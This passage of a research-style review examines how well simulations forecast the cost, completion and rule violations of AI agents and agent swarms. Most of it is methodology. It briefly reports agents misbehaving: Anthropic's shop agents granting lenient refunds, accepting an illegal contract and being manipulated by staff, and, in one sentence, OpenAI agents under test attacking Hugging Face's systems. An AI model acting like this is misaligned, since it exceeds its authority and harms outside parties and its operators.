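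*Vidur* (2024) introduced a Microsoft Research simulator that predicts these delays without running the model. Developers first time basic operations on a real GPU. The simulator uses those measurements to predict how long each step will take, and also simulates how requests arrive, wait and share the machine. *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) reports that Vidur's search for the best way to run a 70-billion-parameter model takes about one hour on an ordinary processor, while real tests would take roughly 42,000 GPU-hours.

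*Simulate Before You Scale* (Guhathakurta, Toslali et al., 2026) describes BLIS, a later simulator from IBM that does not need new measurements for each model and GPU. It estimates running times from the model's design and the GPU's specifications, with corrections fitted once to 15 real experiments. Its median error for response time was 6.7% over 36 experiments. In the same study, the median errors of Vidur and two other tools ranged from 17% to 619%, and were highest outside the conditions the tools were calibrated for. IBM's researchers made this comparison themselves, so the ranking needs an independent check.

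These errors can change the hardware bill. BLIS found a four-GPU arrangement that met a target for how quickly replies start. The other tools either recommended twice as many GPUs or chose arrangements that were too slow under load.

Older simulators send each request at its recorded time, but an agent's next request depends on when the previous one finishes. *AgentServeSim* (Rajib, Zheng and Lou, 2026) therefore sends the next request only after the simulated one has finished and the recorded tool time has passed. Across 20 combinations of hardware, model, agent and load, its mean completion time differed from a real system's by at most 5.5%. *Simthesizer* (2026) reports an average error of 2.51% in throughput, the amount of work done per second, on two agent benchmarks with predefined workflows.

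These small errors concern only machine time. Rajib and colleagues gave the simulator and the real system the same recorded inputs, output lengths and tool times, so the agent's choices could not cause a difference. Two tools for testing real servers do the same. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) describes making the model write as many tokens as in the recording and pausing for the recorded tool time. *AgentReplay* (2026) follows the recorded sequence of calls instead of letting the agent choose again. This is a fair way to compare servers, but it can't predict the cost of a candidate that makes different choices. In the earlier example, if the recorded agent made 20 calls and the candidate makes 30, even a perfect simulation of the machines would give only about half the candidate's input.

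Comparisons of server settings may carry over to production better than absolute costs. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) compared two ways of deciding which stored results to keep in memory, using both confidential production traces and artificial traces generated with the same main statistical patterns. The better method improved performance by a factor of 2.45 on the real traces and 2.50 on the artificial ones.

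The computing work per session can also jump when the agents' behavior hasn't changed. In *Inside the Trap*, Valse and Jannesari (2026) sent a burst of 200 extra agent sessions to servers that could otherwise handle the load. While the agents waited for their tools, new work pushed their stored results out of memory. The servers then had to process each agent's whole history again, which lengthened the queue and caused more results to be lost. In all 30 runs with a burst, the servers reused no stored results for the remaining two hours or so of the test, and processing input took about 16 times as much work per session. In matching runs without the burst, the servers kept working normally. The sessions were artificial and the models small, but a forecast based on average load would miss this jump. Valse and Jannesari's mathematical model of an overloaded server matched the average length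 of the inputs processed to within 3% in 50 of 57 runs that had become stuck in this way, but they made this comparison after the runs, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast would be.

### Dry runs from past traces

Some developers estimate cost without running the agent or a detailed model of the machines. *Simulate (digital-twin dry-run)* describes how Bernstein, a tool for coordinating coding agents, does a dry run of a plan of tasks supplied by the user. The dry run replaces the language models with mock versions and uses records of past runs, by default up to 50 for each type of agent, to estimate a median and a 90th-percentile cost for each task. If there are no past runs, it uses cautious default values. The user can set a budget, and the dry run returns an error if the 90th-percentile forecast, which includes retries, exceeds it.

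The documentation doesn't compare estimates with actual spending, so this example illustrates a practice but doesn't show that it is accurate. The two percentiles can also miss the most expensive runs. In the shop example, the median and the 90th percentile are both 4.8 cents, but the 5% of runs that get stuck account for 40% of spending. A record of only 50 past runs also has an 8% chance of containing no stuck runs. A developer forecasting the total bill should therefore repeatedly add up the costs of many simulated runs and report the range of totals.

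### Simulated costs and actual bills

None of these studies compares a simulated cost with a production bill. The closest is *OracleProto* (2026), a benchmark of forecasting by language models, which reports both calculated and invoiced costs for a set of research runs. It calculates from recorded tokens and standard prices that the forecasting calls cost $949.50. The reported invoices total $830.80, including $104.09 for a separate filter. The two totals may not cover the same requests, so the difference is not a reliable measure of error, but it suggests that even recorded token counts and public prices may not reproduce an invoice exactly.

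Reports of overspending show that AI budgets can be badly wrong, but they don't test simulations. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months, according to Mint's *Companies are scrambling to curtail soaring AI costs*, and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool. Thoughtworks' *Does every feature we build with AI need a token budget?* attributes the overrun mainly to adoption. The share of Uber's 5,000 engineers using Claude Code rose from 32% to 84%, which would multiply spending by about 2.6 even if the cost per user stayed the same. A simulation could have predicted the cost of each run perfectly and still missed this increase. Salesforce's first token budget for coding agents was also far too low, according to Newcomer's *‘Tokenmaxxing’ Starts to Fade as Companies Eye Agentic Coding Costs*.

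Spending limits reduce the damage from a bad forecast, but 21% of companies in a VentureBeat survey could not stop runaway agent spending in real time (Plumb, 2026, *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*). Companies can also pay by result. The software company Intercom charges customers only for queries that its support agent resolves, so it bears the cost of failed and overlong runs and has a stronger reason than its customers to forecast them.

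## Many agents acting together

A developer who has forecast the cost, completion rate and violation rate of one agent could try to forecast a swarm by adding up the forecasts for each agent. If a refund agent costs the kitchen shop 7.56 cents per run, 100 agents should cost $7.56 for one run each. This total is right on average as long as the presence of other agents doesn't change how each one behaves. It stays right even if the agents tend to succeed and fail together, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts are related.

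Completion is harder to add up, because a swarm's job often depends on several agents. Suppose a job has ten parts, one for each agent, and each agent succeeds 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the swarm completes 60% of jobs (0.95¹⁰). If all ten agents fail on the same jobs, it completes 95%. Shared failures raise completion here, but they make checks less reliable. Three agents that each miss 10% of wrongful refunds will together let through one in 1,000 if their misses are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same cases. Tests of single agents can't show whether failures are independent or shared.

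### Shared tools

Suppose the shop's payment service accepts 100 calls a minute and each agent makes three. A simulation with 30 agents would make 90 calls a minute and never reach the limit, so it would not show the problems that arise with 40. Forty agents make 120 calls, and the service rejects 20. If the agents repeat those 20 in the next minute while also serving new customers, 140 calls arrive and the service rejects 40. The backlog grows by 20 calls every minute. Each rejection leads to another model call, which costs money, and unexpected tool failures are also a common cause of misbehaviour.

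Cursor, which sells a programming tool with built-in agents, ran into a similar problem when many agents edited the same program. Lin describes the company's experiments in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, which it published in July 2026. In Cursor's swarm, planner agents split a goal into pieces and worker agents carry them out. The swarm had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without the original code, its tests or internet access. Cursor ran an old and a new version of the swarm with the same models and time limit.

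With Grok 4.5 in every role, the old swarm saved about 68,000 changes to the code in roughly two hours, 70 times the new swarm's pace. Most of this work was wasted. The agents produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, in which two agents' changes to the same file clash, and 1,173 agents had worked on the most contested file. Cursor paused the run. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, and its database answered 80% of the test queries correctly. Cursor had given the new swarm shared records of design decisions, a way to split files that had grown too large, and a neutral agent to settle conflicts.

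Both swarms used Grok 4.5, so testing that model on its own would have given the same forecast for the swarm that worked and the one Cursor had to stop. Changing the model can also disrupt a working swarm. Cursor wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model fell into runaway spirals that Cursor had not seen with the other models, and the company had no time to adjust the instructions.

### Errors that spread and errors in common

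One agent's mistake can become another agent's input. Suppose the shop uses two agents to handle each refund. The first reads the order and reports that the kettle arrived six days ago, when it actually arrived 36 days ago. The second correctly applies the 30-day rule to the wrong date and issues a refund that breaks the rule. The second agent would pass a test that used accurate dates.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this a cascading reliability failure in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. The report covers groups of agents that all belong to one organisation and describes five other ways these groups can fail. Agents may misunderstand each other or lose information in messages, share the same weaknesses, agree with each other's errors, make wrong assumptions about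 what other agents know, or pursue goals that make sense individually but harm the group.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team and reported the best-known figures for the spread of errors. Independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, and teams with a coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them. A coordinator assigns the work and checks the results. Both figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They are easy to misread as the increase in failed tasks, which they don't measure.

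Kim and colleagues put the amplification at only about 1.1 to 1.3 when measured by failed tasks. Their average success rates imply even less for some teams. Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, teams with a coordinator 53.7% and independent teams 63.0%. A developer therefore can't forecast a team's failure rate by multiplying a single agent's rate by 17, which here would give more than 100%.

Copies of one model are likely to share weaknesses, so a second copy may be a poor check on the first. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small, real shop in the company's offices, run by a version of Claude called Claudius. Anthropic added a manager agent to stop Claudius giving away too much. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents also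 accepted a contract to sell onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts.

Anthropic attributes the manager's blind spots to its running on the same model as Claudius. Cursor tried to avoid this problem by varying its review agents. Some saw a worker's whole transcript, others saw only the code, and some used different models. Lin reports that no single kind of review caught everything but that reviewers with different weaknesses complemented each other. He gives no figures for how much each kind of review contributed.

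### Agents that respond to one another

Suppose the shop has a pricing agent that cuts the price of kettles when stock is high, and a purchasing agent that orders more kettles when sales rise. A price cut increases sales, so the purchasing agent places a large order, stock rises and the pricing agent cuts the price again. Both agents are following their instructions, and the loop won't appear if the developer tests them separately with fixed sales and stock figures.

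Competition can have a similar effect. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built an artificial market with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. A customer's agent searches for, say, a Mexican restaurant with certain dishes and outdoor seating. It then messages restaurants, receives proposals and pays for one. The researchers measured consumer welfare as the value of the orders that met every requirement, minus all the money spent.

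The customer agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market. The 60% figure is from GPT-4.1, which chose the third proposal 13.3% of the time in the same test. A business agent's sales therefore depend heavily on how quickly its rivals reply, and a test with one customer and one business would miss this effect.

Larger markets also gave the agents more chances to choose badly. When searches returned 100 businesses instead of three, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A welfare forecast based on three-result searches would have been nearly right for GPT-4o and far too high for Sonnet 4. The size of this effect evidently depends on the model, so a developer can't measure it with one model and apply the result to others.

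All these results come from invented customers and businesses. Bansal and colleagues compared the outcomes with the best possible purchases and with simple rules, such as buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, but not with a real market. Their agents also didn't learn from earlier rounds, whereas real businesses would soon notice that fast replies win orders and adjust.

The effects that agents have on each other can take a long time to appear. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and its manager had been chatting all night, and that their conversations had drifted into "eternal transcendence". A simulation of only customer requests would have no idle nights in which this could happen. The messages also cost money, and each one costs more as the conversation history grows. In Cursor's old swarm, conflicts were still accelerating when the company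 stopped the run, so a forecast of their number based on the opening minutes would have been too low.

### How many independent runs a swarm provides

Dependence between agents reduces the amount of information in a simulation. If the outcomes of any two agents in the same swarm have a correlation of r, then N runs in swarms of m agents are worth only

N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent runs. The same correction applies to repeated runs of one customer script. With 10,000 runs in swarms of 100 and r = 0.05, the effective number is 10,000/5.95, or about 1,680. For a completion rate near 80%, the 95% margin grows from 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points. A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice between two agents, but each agent in the swarm has 99 others to be correlated with.

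Making the swarms larger hardly helps. At a within-swarm correlation of 0.05, 100 swarms are equivalent to at most 100/0.05 = 2,000 independent runs, however many agents each one contains. Doubling the number of swarms doubles the effective number of runs.

A developer can estimate r from how much completion rates vary between swarms. For 100-agent swarms, the standard deviation would be 4 percentage points if the agents were independent and about 10 points if r were 0.05. The estimate is rough with few swarms, since ten swarms give the standard deviation only to within about 25%.

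The same variation occurs in production. Suppose the shop runs one swarm of 100 agents, each handling one request, and the forecast for the average swarm is exactly right. The swarm's actual completion rate will still fall outside a 3-point tolerance about three quarters of the time. More simulation can't reduce this variation, so the shop would have to accept a wider tolerance or forecast the average over many swarms.

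When violations are strongly correlated across agents, a simulation can make them look much rarer than they are. Suppose a fault makes all 100 agents in a swarm break a rule together in 1% of swarms, so that the rule is broken in 1% of runs. A simulation of 50 swarms would have a 61% chance of containing no violation. A developer who saw none and treated the 5,000 runs as independent would apply the rule of three and conclude that the violation rate was at most 0.06%. The true rate is almost 17 times as high, and when the fault occurs in production, the shop will face 100 violations at once.

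The formula assumes that every pair of agents in a swarm has the same correlation and that separate swarms don't affect each other. If all the shop's swarms use the same payment service, one outage can affect them all, and the effective number of runs is even lower than the formula gives.

### What simulations of swarms leave out

Instead of adding up results for single agents, a developer can simulate the whole swarm. Reid and colleagues describe simulation as the main method of testing before release, because only a run over time shows how agents' histories change their decisions. In a simulation, the developer can add agents until the behaviour changes abruptly, remove access to a tool, or insert a faulty agent to see whether the others detect it.

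They also list simplifications that make such tests feasible but limit what the tests can predict. Developers may examine one agent at a time, which hides weaknesses shared by all copies of that agent. They may provide only a few tools, although an agent that chooses well among three might choose badly among 30. Game-like scenarios may not carry over to real work, and short tests can end before the agents adapt to each other. Structured inputs can hide an agent's trouble with the messy information it will receive in production.

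Adding detail removes some of these problems, but Reid and colleagues point out that a more complex simulation can look more realistic in general while becoming harder to calibrate to a particular deployment. If the kitchen shop's developer adds couriers, suppliers and staff to the simulator, the developer needs to know how often the shop's own couriers lose parcels, how quickly its suppliers answer and when its staff step in. Ten such settings with three plausible values each give 59,049 combinations. Many of these may reproduce last month's completion rate but give different forecasts for a larger swarm.

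The agents should be set up exactly as they will be in production. Reid and colleagues warn that giving an agent a new tool or rewording its instructions can change how the whole swarm behaves. They suggest rewording the instructions without changing their meaning to see whether the results hold. They also recommend repeating each simulation, since the same swarm can behave differently by chance, and provoking rare failures instead of waiting for them to appear.

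A small pilot with real users avoids many of these gaps, but it can still mislead because people usually supervise a pilot more closely than a full release and may correct coordination problems before anyone records them. The separation between a test and the real world can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The Gradient Institute's analysis draws on reasoning and earlier research. It doesn't compare a simulated swarm with a deployed one, so it can't show which of these gaps causes the largest errors. Reid and colleagues suggest allowing for them with a safety factor.

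### Predicting success from team structure

Kim and colleagues tried to predict how well a team will do from measurable features of the model, the task and the team. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with each model working alone and in four kinds of team, in 260 configurations overall. The teams were independent, led by a coordinator, made up of members who debated with each other, or hybrids that combined a coordinator with direct messages between members. Teams and single agents had the same overall computing budget, so each team member could take fewer steps than an agent working alone.

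The table shows average success rates for three of the five arrangements. Kim and colleagues report some of these rates only as changes from the single agent's rate, so the rounded figures are calculated from those changes.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent team | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 21% | 32% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
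| Office tasks | 62.9% | 56% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In the Minecraft tasks, the steps depend on each other. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item in three turns. A team used separate agents to find the recipe, check the materials and make the item, although only the last agent's work was necessary. Single-agent results would not have shown that adding a coordinator would nearly double success on financial analysis and halve it on the Minecraft tasks.

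The researchers then fitted a statistical model with 20 parameters, including the AI model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. On configurations left out of the fitting, it explained 37.3% of the variation in success. A version with only four parameters, based on ability, tools and the number of agents, explained 36.0%. The difference is negligible, since the full version's result varied by about 17 percentage points between parts of the data. The full version also scored worst of the four compared on AIC, a measure that penalises unnecessary parameters.

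The gain may be small partly because Kim and colleagues gave each type of team a single value for each coordination measure, whatever the task. Those measures then add little information beyond the team type. A forecaster might do better by measuring coordination on the specific task, but that requires running the team first.

The method was better at choosing between arrangements. It picked the best of the five for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 54% when it used only the model's ability and 20% for guessing. However, these configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the fitting data. When the researchers left out a whole benchmark, absolute success rates were hard to predict. For newer AI models on the web research benchmark, the forecasts missed by an average of 7.7 percentage points, or 6.1 points for teams alone, both more than twice a 3-point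 tolerance.

Their most dependable finding is that extra agents bring little benefit once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark for software and command-line tasks. A developer could use this finding to guess whether a team of agents is worth trying. All the tests used benchmarks, so they don't show whether the finding or the forecasts hold in production.

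### The cost of a swarm

Multiplying one agent's cost by the number of agents can overestimate or underestimate the total. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, a single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task. Three independent agents took 11.4 turns in total, about half of what multiplication would predict. Hybrid teams of at most four agents took 44.3 turns, about six times as many as one agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in web development tasks, tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose.

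In Cursor's SQLite experiment, the cost depended heavily on the choice of models. It ranged from $1,339, with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, to $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in both roles. The workers accounted for $411 of the cheaper run and $9,373 of the more expensive one. After four hours, the new swarm's databases answered between 73% and 85% of the test queries correctly, depending on the models, and all of them later reached 100%.

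Lin emphasises the savings from giving routine work to cheaper models, but the number of tokens seems to have mattered more than their price. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives totals from Cursor's chart of 2.6 billion tokens for the cheaper run and 14.7 billion for the more expensive one. If these totals cover the same runs as the costs, the GPT-5.5 swarm used 5.7 times as many tokens at an average price only 1.4 times as high. A forecast that took the token count from one swarm and the prices from another would have missed most of the difference in cost.

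The choice of planner also changed how much the workers cost. When Cursor replaced Opus 4.8 with Claude Fable 5 as the planner, the planning bill fell slightly, because Fable used far fewer tokens at about twice the price per token. But the Composer workers needed several times as many tokens, and the whole run cost substantially more. A developer who measured planners and workers separately and added the results would have predicted a small saving.

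These are a vendor's own figures for one program with an unusually complete specification. Lin doesn't report repeating any configuration, so chance may explain some of the differences. The experiment shows that the costs of a swarm's parts depend on one another, but Cursor made no forecast beforehand, so it doesn't test a way of predicting those costs.

### Comparing simulated and real swarms

Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending business, and Project Vend, a real shop, come close to providing the comparison a forecaster needs. Andon Labs created Vending-Bench and built Project Vend's equipment and software with Anthropic. In its account of the shop, Anthropic writes that such simulations "only get you so far", but it doesn't compare simulated profits with real ones. The shop therefore provides examples of what a simulation might miss, but not a measure of how large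 the resulting error would be.

Many of those examples involve customers who treated the shop as a game. Employees talked Claudius into unwise deals. During a vote to name the manager agent, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had backed a colleague's suggestion. Claudius believed this, mistook the vote on the manager's name for a vote on who should be manager, and announced that the colleague was now the chief executive. Over several months the staff grew tired of such tricks, which probably helped the shop's results. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, who received their own installation, found new ways to get free goods. A simulation calibrated to Anthropic's staff in the first month could have been wrong for the same staff later and for the journalists.

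The shop became more profitable in its second phase, and weeks with losses largely disappeared. But Anthropic had also introduced newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, and it suspects that the business may have started to make money in spite of the manager agent. The most useful new agent designed clothing and other branded goods, and Anthropic attributes its success partly to its clearly separate role. With only three agents and so many changes at once, the project can't show how performance depends on the size or structure of a swarm.

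No published study appears to compare a simulated swarm with the same swarm in production on cost, completion and violations together. Such a study would need many separate swarms. For swarms of 100 agents with r = 0.05, checking an 80% completion rate to within 3 points would take about 41 production swarms, even if the forecast had no chance error. At the prices Cursor reports, 41 swarms would cost between $55,000 and $433,000. Checking a rate of 20 violations per 100,000 runs to within a factor of two would take about 2,400 swarms if violations were as correlated as completions.

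## Using a simulation to choose a version or clear it for release

A developer can use a simulation to choose which of several versions to try first, or to decide whether a version is safe enough to release. To choose a version, the developer only needs the simulation to rank them correctly, so an error that affects every version equally does no harm. To clear a version for release, the developer needs to know that its real failure rate is below some limit, so the same error can lead to the wrong decision. Choosing the wrong version is also less serious, because a live test with a few thousand customers can reveal the mistake. A wrongly cleared agent may break a rule many times before anyone notices.

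### Nubank's simulated customers

*Screen Before You Serve* describes how the bank Nubank uses a simulator, Snowglobe, to screen new versions of two customer-service agents. The Card Delivery agent tells customers where their new card is and can order a replacement. Its successor, Card Management, handles a wider range of card requests and is the bank's busiest chat agent in Brazil. Guardrails AI makes Snowglobe, and two of its staff co-wrote the paper.

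Snowglobe starts from a description of the agent and its tools, and can also use old conversations. It generates customers, each with a goal, a writing style and a few facts, such as when the bank posted the card. The language model that plays the customer also answers the agent's tool calls, using those facts instead of a database, so a card that is lost at the first tool call is still lost at the second.

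Nubank tested the simulator on four versions of Card Delivery that it had already released. For each version, it compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones. A model judge marked every conversation as a pass or a fail on five criteria, including whether the agent handled a replacement card correctly, checked the delivery data and kept its replies short. A version's score is its average failure rate across the five criteria.

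The simulated conversations were much longer than the real ones. The customer sent six or more messages in 55.0% of simulated conversations, compared with 24.0% of real ones, and a quarter of the simulated conversations reached the simulator's limit of eight. The median simulated customer typed 111 words in total, against 19 for the median real customer. Seven Nubank experts read 100 conversations without the tool calls and correctly labelled 77 as real or simulated.

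### Four versions in simulation and production

Nubank also built a simpler simulator for comparison, in which one language model was instructed to play the customer and another to answer tool calls. The table shows the failure rates from both simulators.

| Version | Production | Snowglobe | Snowglobe's error | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | −7.7 points | 45.3% |
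| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | +11.9 points | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | −2.5 points | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | +0.6 points | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly ranked version 4 best and version 2 worst, but reversed versions 1 and 3. Its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the production scores. Five of the six pairs of versions were in the right order, so Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.67.

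Four versions are too few to establish a correlation. If the simulated and real scores were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 26% of the time. A random ordering would get five or more of the six pairs right one time in six. Three of the five correct pairs involve version 2, so they are hardly independent successes. *Screen Before You Serve* reports that version 4 scored best in 97% of random resamples of the Snowglobe conversations. This shows that 250 conversations per version were enough to identify the version that scores best in Snowglobe, but the comparison with real scores still rests on only four versions.

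Snowglobe's scores were within 3 points of the production scores for versions 3 and 4 only. For versions 2 to 4, its average error was 5.0 points. If the versions are numbered in order of release, predicting that each would score the same in production as the one before it would have given an average error of 5.6 points. Snowglobe also exaggerated some changes between versions. From version 1 to version 2, the failure rate rose by 2.9 points in production and by 22.5 points in simulation.

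The simpler simulator had the same average error as Snowglobe across the four versions, about 5.7 points, but it ranked version 4 last. A developer who relied on it would have discarded the version that did best with real customers. Average error is therefore a poor way to choose a simulator for comparing versions.

All these scores depend on the judge. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Nubank paper, compared the judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of three human analysts. They agreed in 73% to 89% of cases on four of the five criteria, though the 89% comes from a test set of only about 27 conversations. If a judge is right 73% of the time and its errors are equally likely in both directions, a real 10-point difference between versions would appear as less than 5 points. Nubank's judge could also make different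 mistakes on simulated conversations, since it was developed on real ones.

The comparison was also retrospective. Nubank had configured the simulator with other conversations from the same four versions, so the results don't show how accurately the simulator would score a version that no customer had used.

### Screening candidates

At Nubank, developers state a hypothesis, for example that new instructions will reduce needless transfers to staff, and set a criterion for success. They then run the current version and the candidate through the same simulation. Candidates that meet the criterion qualify for a live test, which also settles small or unclear differences, so the simulated scores do not have to be exact. The Card Delivery results fit this policy. All three simulated gaps of more than 20 points were in the right direction, while one of the three gaps below 4 points was in the wrong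 direction.

For Card Management, Nubank screened four revisions of an initial version. A judge found needless transfers in 22.4% of the initial version's simulated conversations and in 34.0%, 28.8%, 34.0% and 16.0% of the revisions'. Three of the four revisions therefore looked worse than the version they would have replaced. The fourth looked better, but the improvement may be due to chance. If Nubank ran 250 conversations per version, as it did for Card Delivery, a gap as large as that between 22.4% and 16.0% would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and more often when a developer picks the best of four revisions.

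Nubank then compared the winner with the old Card Delivery agent in a live A/B test. The self-service rate, the share of sessions in which the customer did not ask for a person, rose by 4.90 percentage points (95% interval 4.08 to 5.71). The transactional net promoter score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage critical of it, rose by 36.69 points (32.81 to 40.57).

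In a second round, Nubank tested 29 configurations of open models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and selected Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to replace GPT-5.2. In the live test, the self-service rate rose by another 8.82 points (interval 7.95 to 9.69), and the slowest replies became about 25% faster. The promoter score did not change significantly, although its interval includes a fall of almost 4 points.

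### What the live gains do and do not prove

The A/B tests are strong evidence that each new agent served customers better than the one it replaced, at least by the self-service rate. They are much weaker evidence that the simulation picked the right candidates, because Nubank reports no live tests of the versions it rejected. The revisions with 34.0% needless transfers might have done just as well with real customers.

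The first test also changed more than the instructions that Nubank had screened. Card Management handles more kinds of request than Card Delivery, so its wider scope could explain much of the gain. A live comparison between the winning revision and the initial version of Card Management would have separated the effect of the instructions from that of the wider scope.

The second test kept the agent's job the same, but the simulated scores did not clearly favour the winner or predict its 8.82-point gain in the live test. Over four criteria, Qwen's average failure rate was 20.9% and GPT-5.2's was 17.2%. Qwen did better on completing conversations but much worse on retrieving information, where it failed 35.2% of the time against GPT-5.2's 2.4%. The simulation was useful because it revealed this weakness, and Nubank revised the instructions before the live test. It also exposed a server set-up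 that could not read the model's tool calls.

Nubank also reports a 4.8-fold speedup, from 21.2 days per version for its Card Delivery agent to 4.4 for its later Card Management agent. The Card Management agent started with the Card Delivery agent's instructions and tools, so simulation may not account for the whole speedup.

A company could measure the value of its screening by running a small live test on a few rejected versions chosen at random. Nubank's earlier work came closer to this. Gupta and colleagues describe ten successive variants of Card Delivery, each of which started with 1% of traffic. Two variants whose failure rates were 20 to 25 points below the original's had the largest gains in promoter score, 37 points, and one that improved little in testing gained almost nothing with customers. This is better evidence than four versions can give. However, Nubank's tests before release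 could use real or simulated conversations, so the agreement may be stronger evidence for the judges than for the simulated customers. The original also had no tools for acting on a customer's card, which left room for improvements that almost any test would detect.

### When versions differ only slightly

*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026), a study by Amazon researchers, applied simulation to much smaller differences. It simulated 67 past tests of marketing material such as banners. For each test, a language model received the profiles of 1,000 real customers and predicted whether each would click on the old and the new version. The study evaluated only the simulated customers, not an agent system.

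The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the real result in 70% of tests, compared with 57% for always predicting that the new version would do better. Hut and Masoero estimate that repeating the real experiment would give the same direction only 69% of the time, because most of the effects were small compared with the noise. They do not treat the 70% as clear evidence of skill, since the simulation tended to predict improvements and most of the real results were improvements. When they sorted results into beneficial, harmful and inconclusive, the simulation matched the real result in 41% of tests, compared with 33% for guessing.

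The simulation also greatly overstated the size of the effects. To correct this, Hut and Masoero had it predict customers' already known behavior from before the experiment, and fitted an adjustment. In the 16 tests where they tried this, the squared error fell about 77-fold. But most of the real effects were small, so a forecast of no effect would also have had a small error. The correction improves predictions of size, but it doesn't show that the simulation can tell a good banner from a bad one.

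### False clearance

For clearing a release, the relevant error is a pass in simulation followed by a failure in real use. Zhan and colleagues define two measures of how well a simulator's verdicts hold up. Each verdict concerns one stated property, such as "the light is off", and can be pass, fail or abstain. Verdict fidelity is the probability that the simulated and real verdicts agree. False clearance risk is the probability of a real failure given a simulated pass:

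P(real verdict = fail | simulated verdict = pass)

A simulator can have high fidelity and still catch no failures. If 2% of real runs fail and the simulator passes every run, its fidelity is 98% and its false clearance risk is 2%. A low false clearance risk can also mislead, because a simulator can achieve it by clearing almost nothing. Zhan and colleagues therefore publish the number of passes and abstentions alongside the rates.

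The researchers measured both in a real home with smart lights. They used a camera as an independent check, after confirming in each session that it could reliably distinguish on from off. In the main set of trials, they sent 240 fixed commands to the lights and to SimuHome, a smart-home simulator. All 240 passed on every property in SimuHome, but the results in the real home varied by property.

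| Property | Real failures among 240 simulated passes | False clearance risk |
|---|---|---|
| Task complete when the command returned | 240 | 100% |
| Light visibly in the right state at the time of the check | 42 | 17.5% |
| Software reporting the right state at the time of the check | 20 | 8.3% |
| Light in the right state after settling | 0 | 0% |

In the 42 visible failures, the lights were still on a fraction of a second after the command to switch them off, but all of them eventually went off. A single "task success" score would have hidden this, and the developer could have obtained any score from 0% to 100% by choosing when and where to check.

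A brief failure matters if something acts on it. Suppose the kitchen shop's refund tool replies "accepted" at once but takes two seconds to update the order record. A second agent that reads the record in that time sees no refund and may issue another. A simulator whose records update instantly would never reproduce this error. The delays can be much longer. In the same home, a television that someone had switched on by other means kept reporting the wrong state for at least about 160 seconds.

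Zhan and colleagues repeated the test with a language model that planned and issued the commands. In 32 trials, 12 passes turned into visible failures and none into settled failures, the same pattern as with fixed commands. Other agents were harder to check because they did not always take the action the scenario called for. Two did so in only 52% to 88% of simulated runs, although one reached 100% after the researchers changed its model and server. This kind of comparison works only if the agent does the same thing in both places, so a developer may be unable to measure the false clearance risk of an erratic candidate.

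### Predicting which passes will fail

Testing every combination of device, command and delay in a real home would defeat the purpose of simulating, so Zhan and colleagues built a risk profile from the trials they had. They grouped the simulation passes by property, direction (on or off) and type of task. A group's predicted risk is the share of its passes that failed in the real home, adjusted with Jeffreys smoothing. Five failures in five passes give a risk of 92%, and none in five gives 8%. When a new task had no group of its own, the profile used the rate of a broader group.

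They froze the profile and tested it on a task it had not covered with physical devices, in which opening a door switches a lamp. The passes in this test came from the home's real control software connected to virtual devices, a setup more realistic than SimuHome. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecast | First test, 36 trials | Second test, 96 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk for every pass | 0.191 | 0.317 |
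| Average rate for the type of task and the timing | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Record of each device's past delays | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

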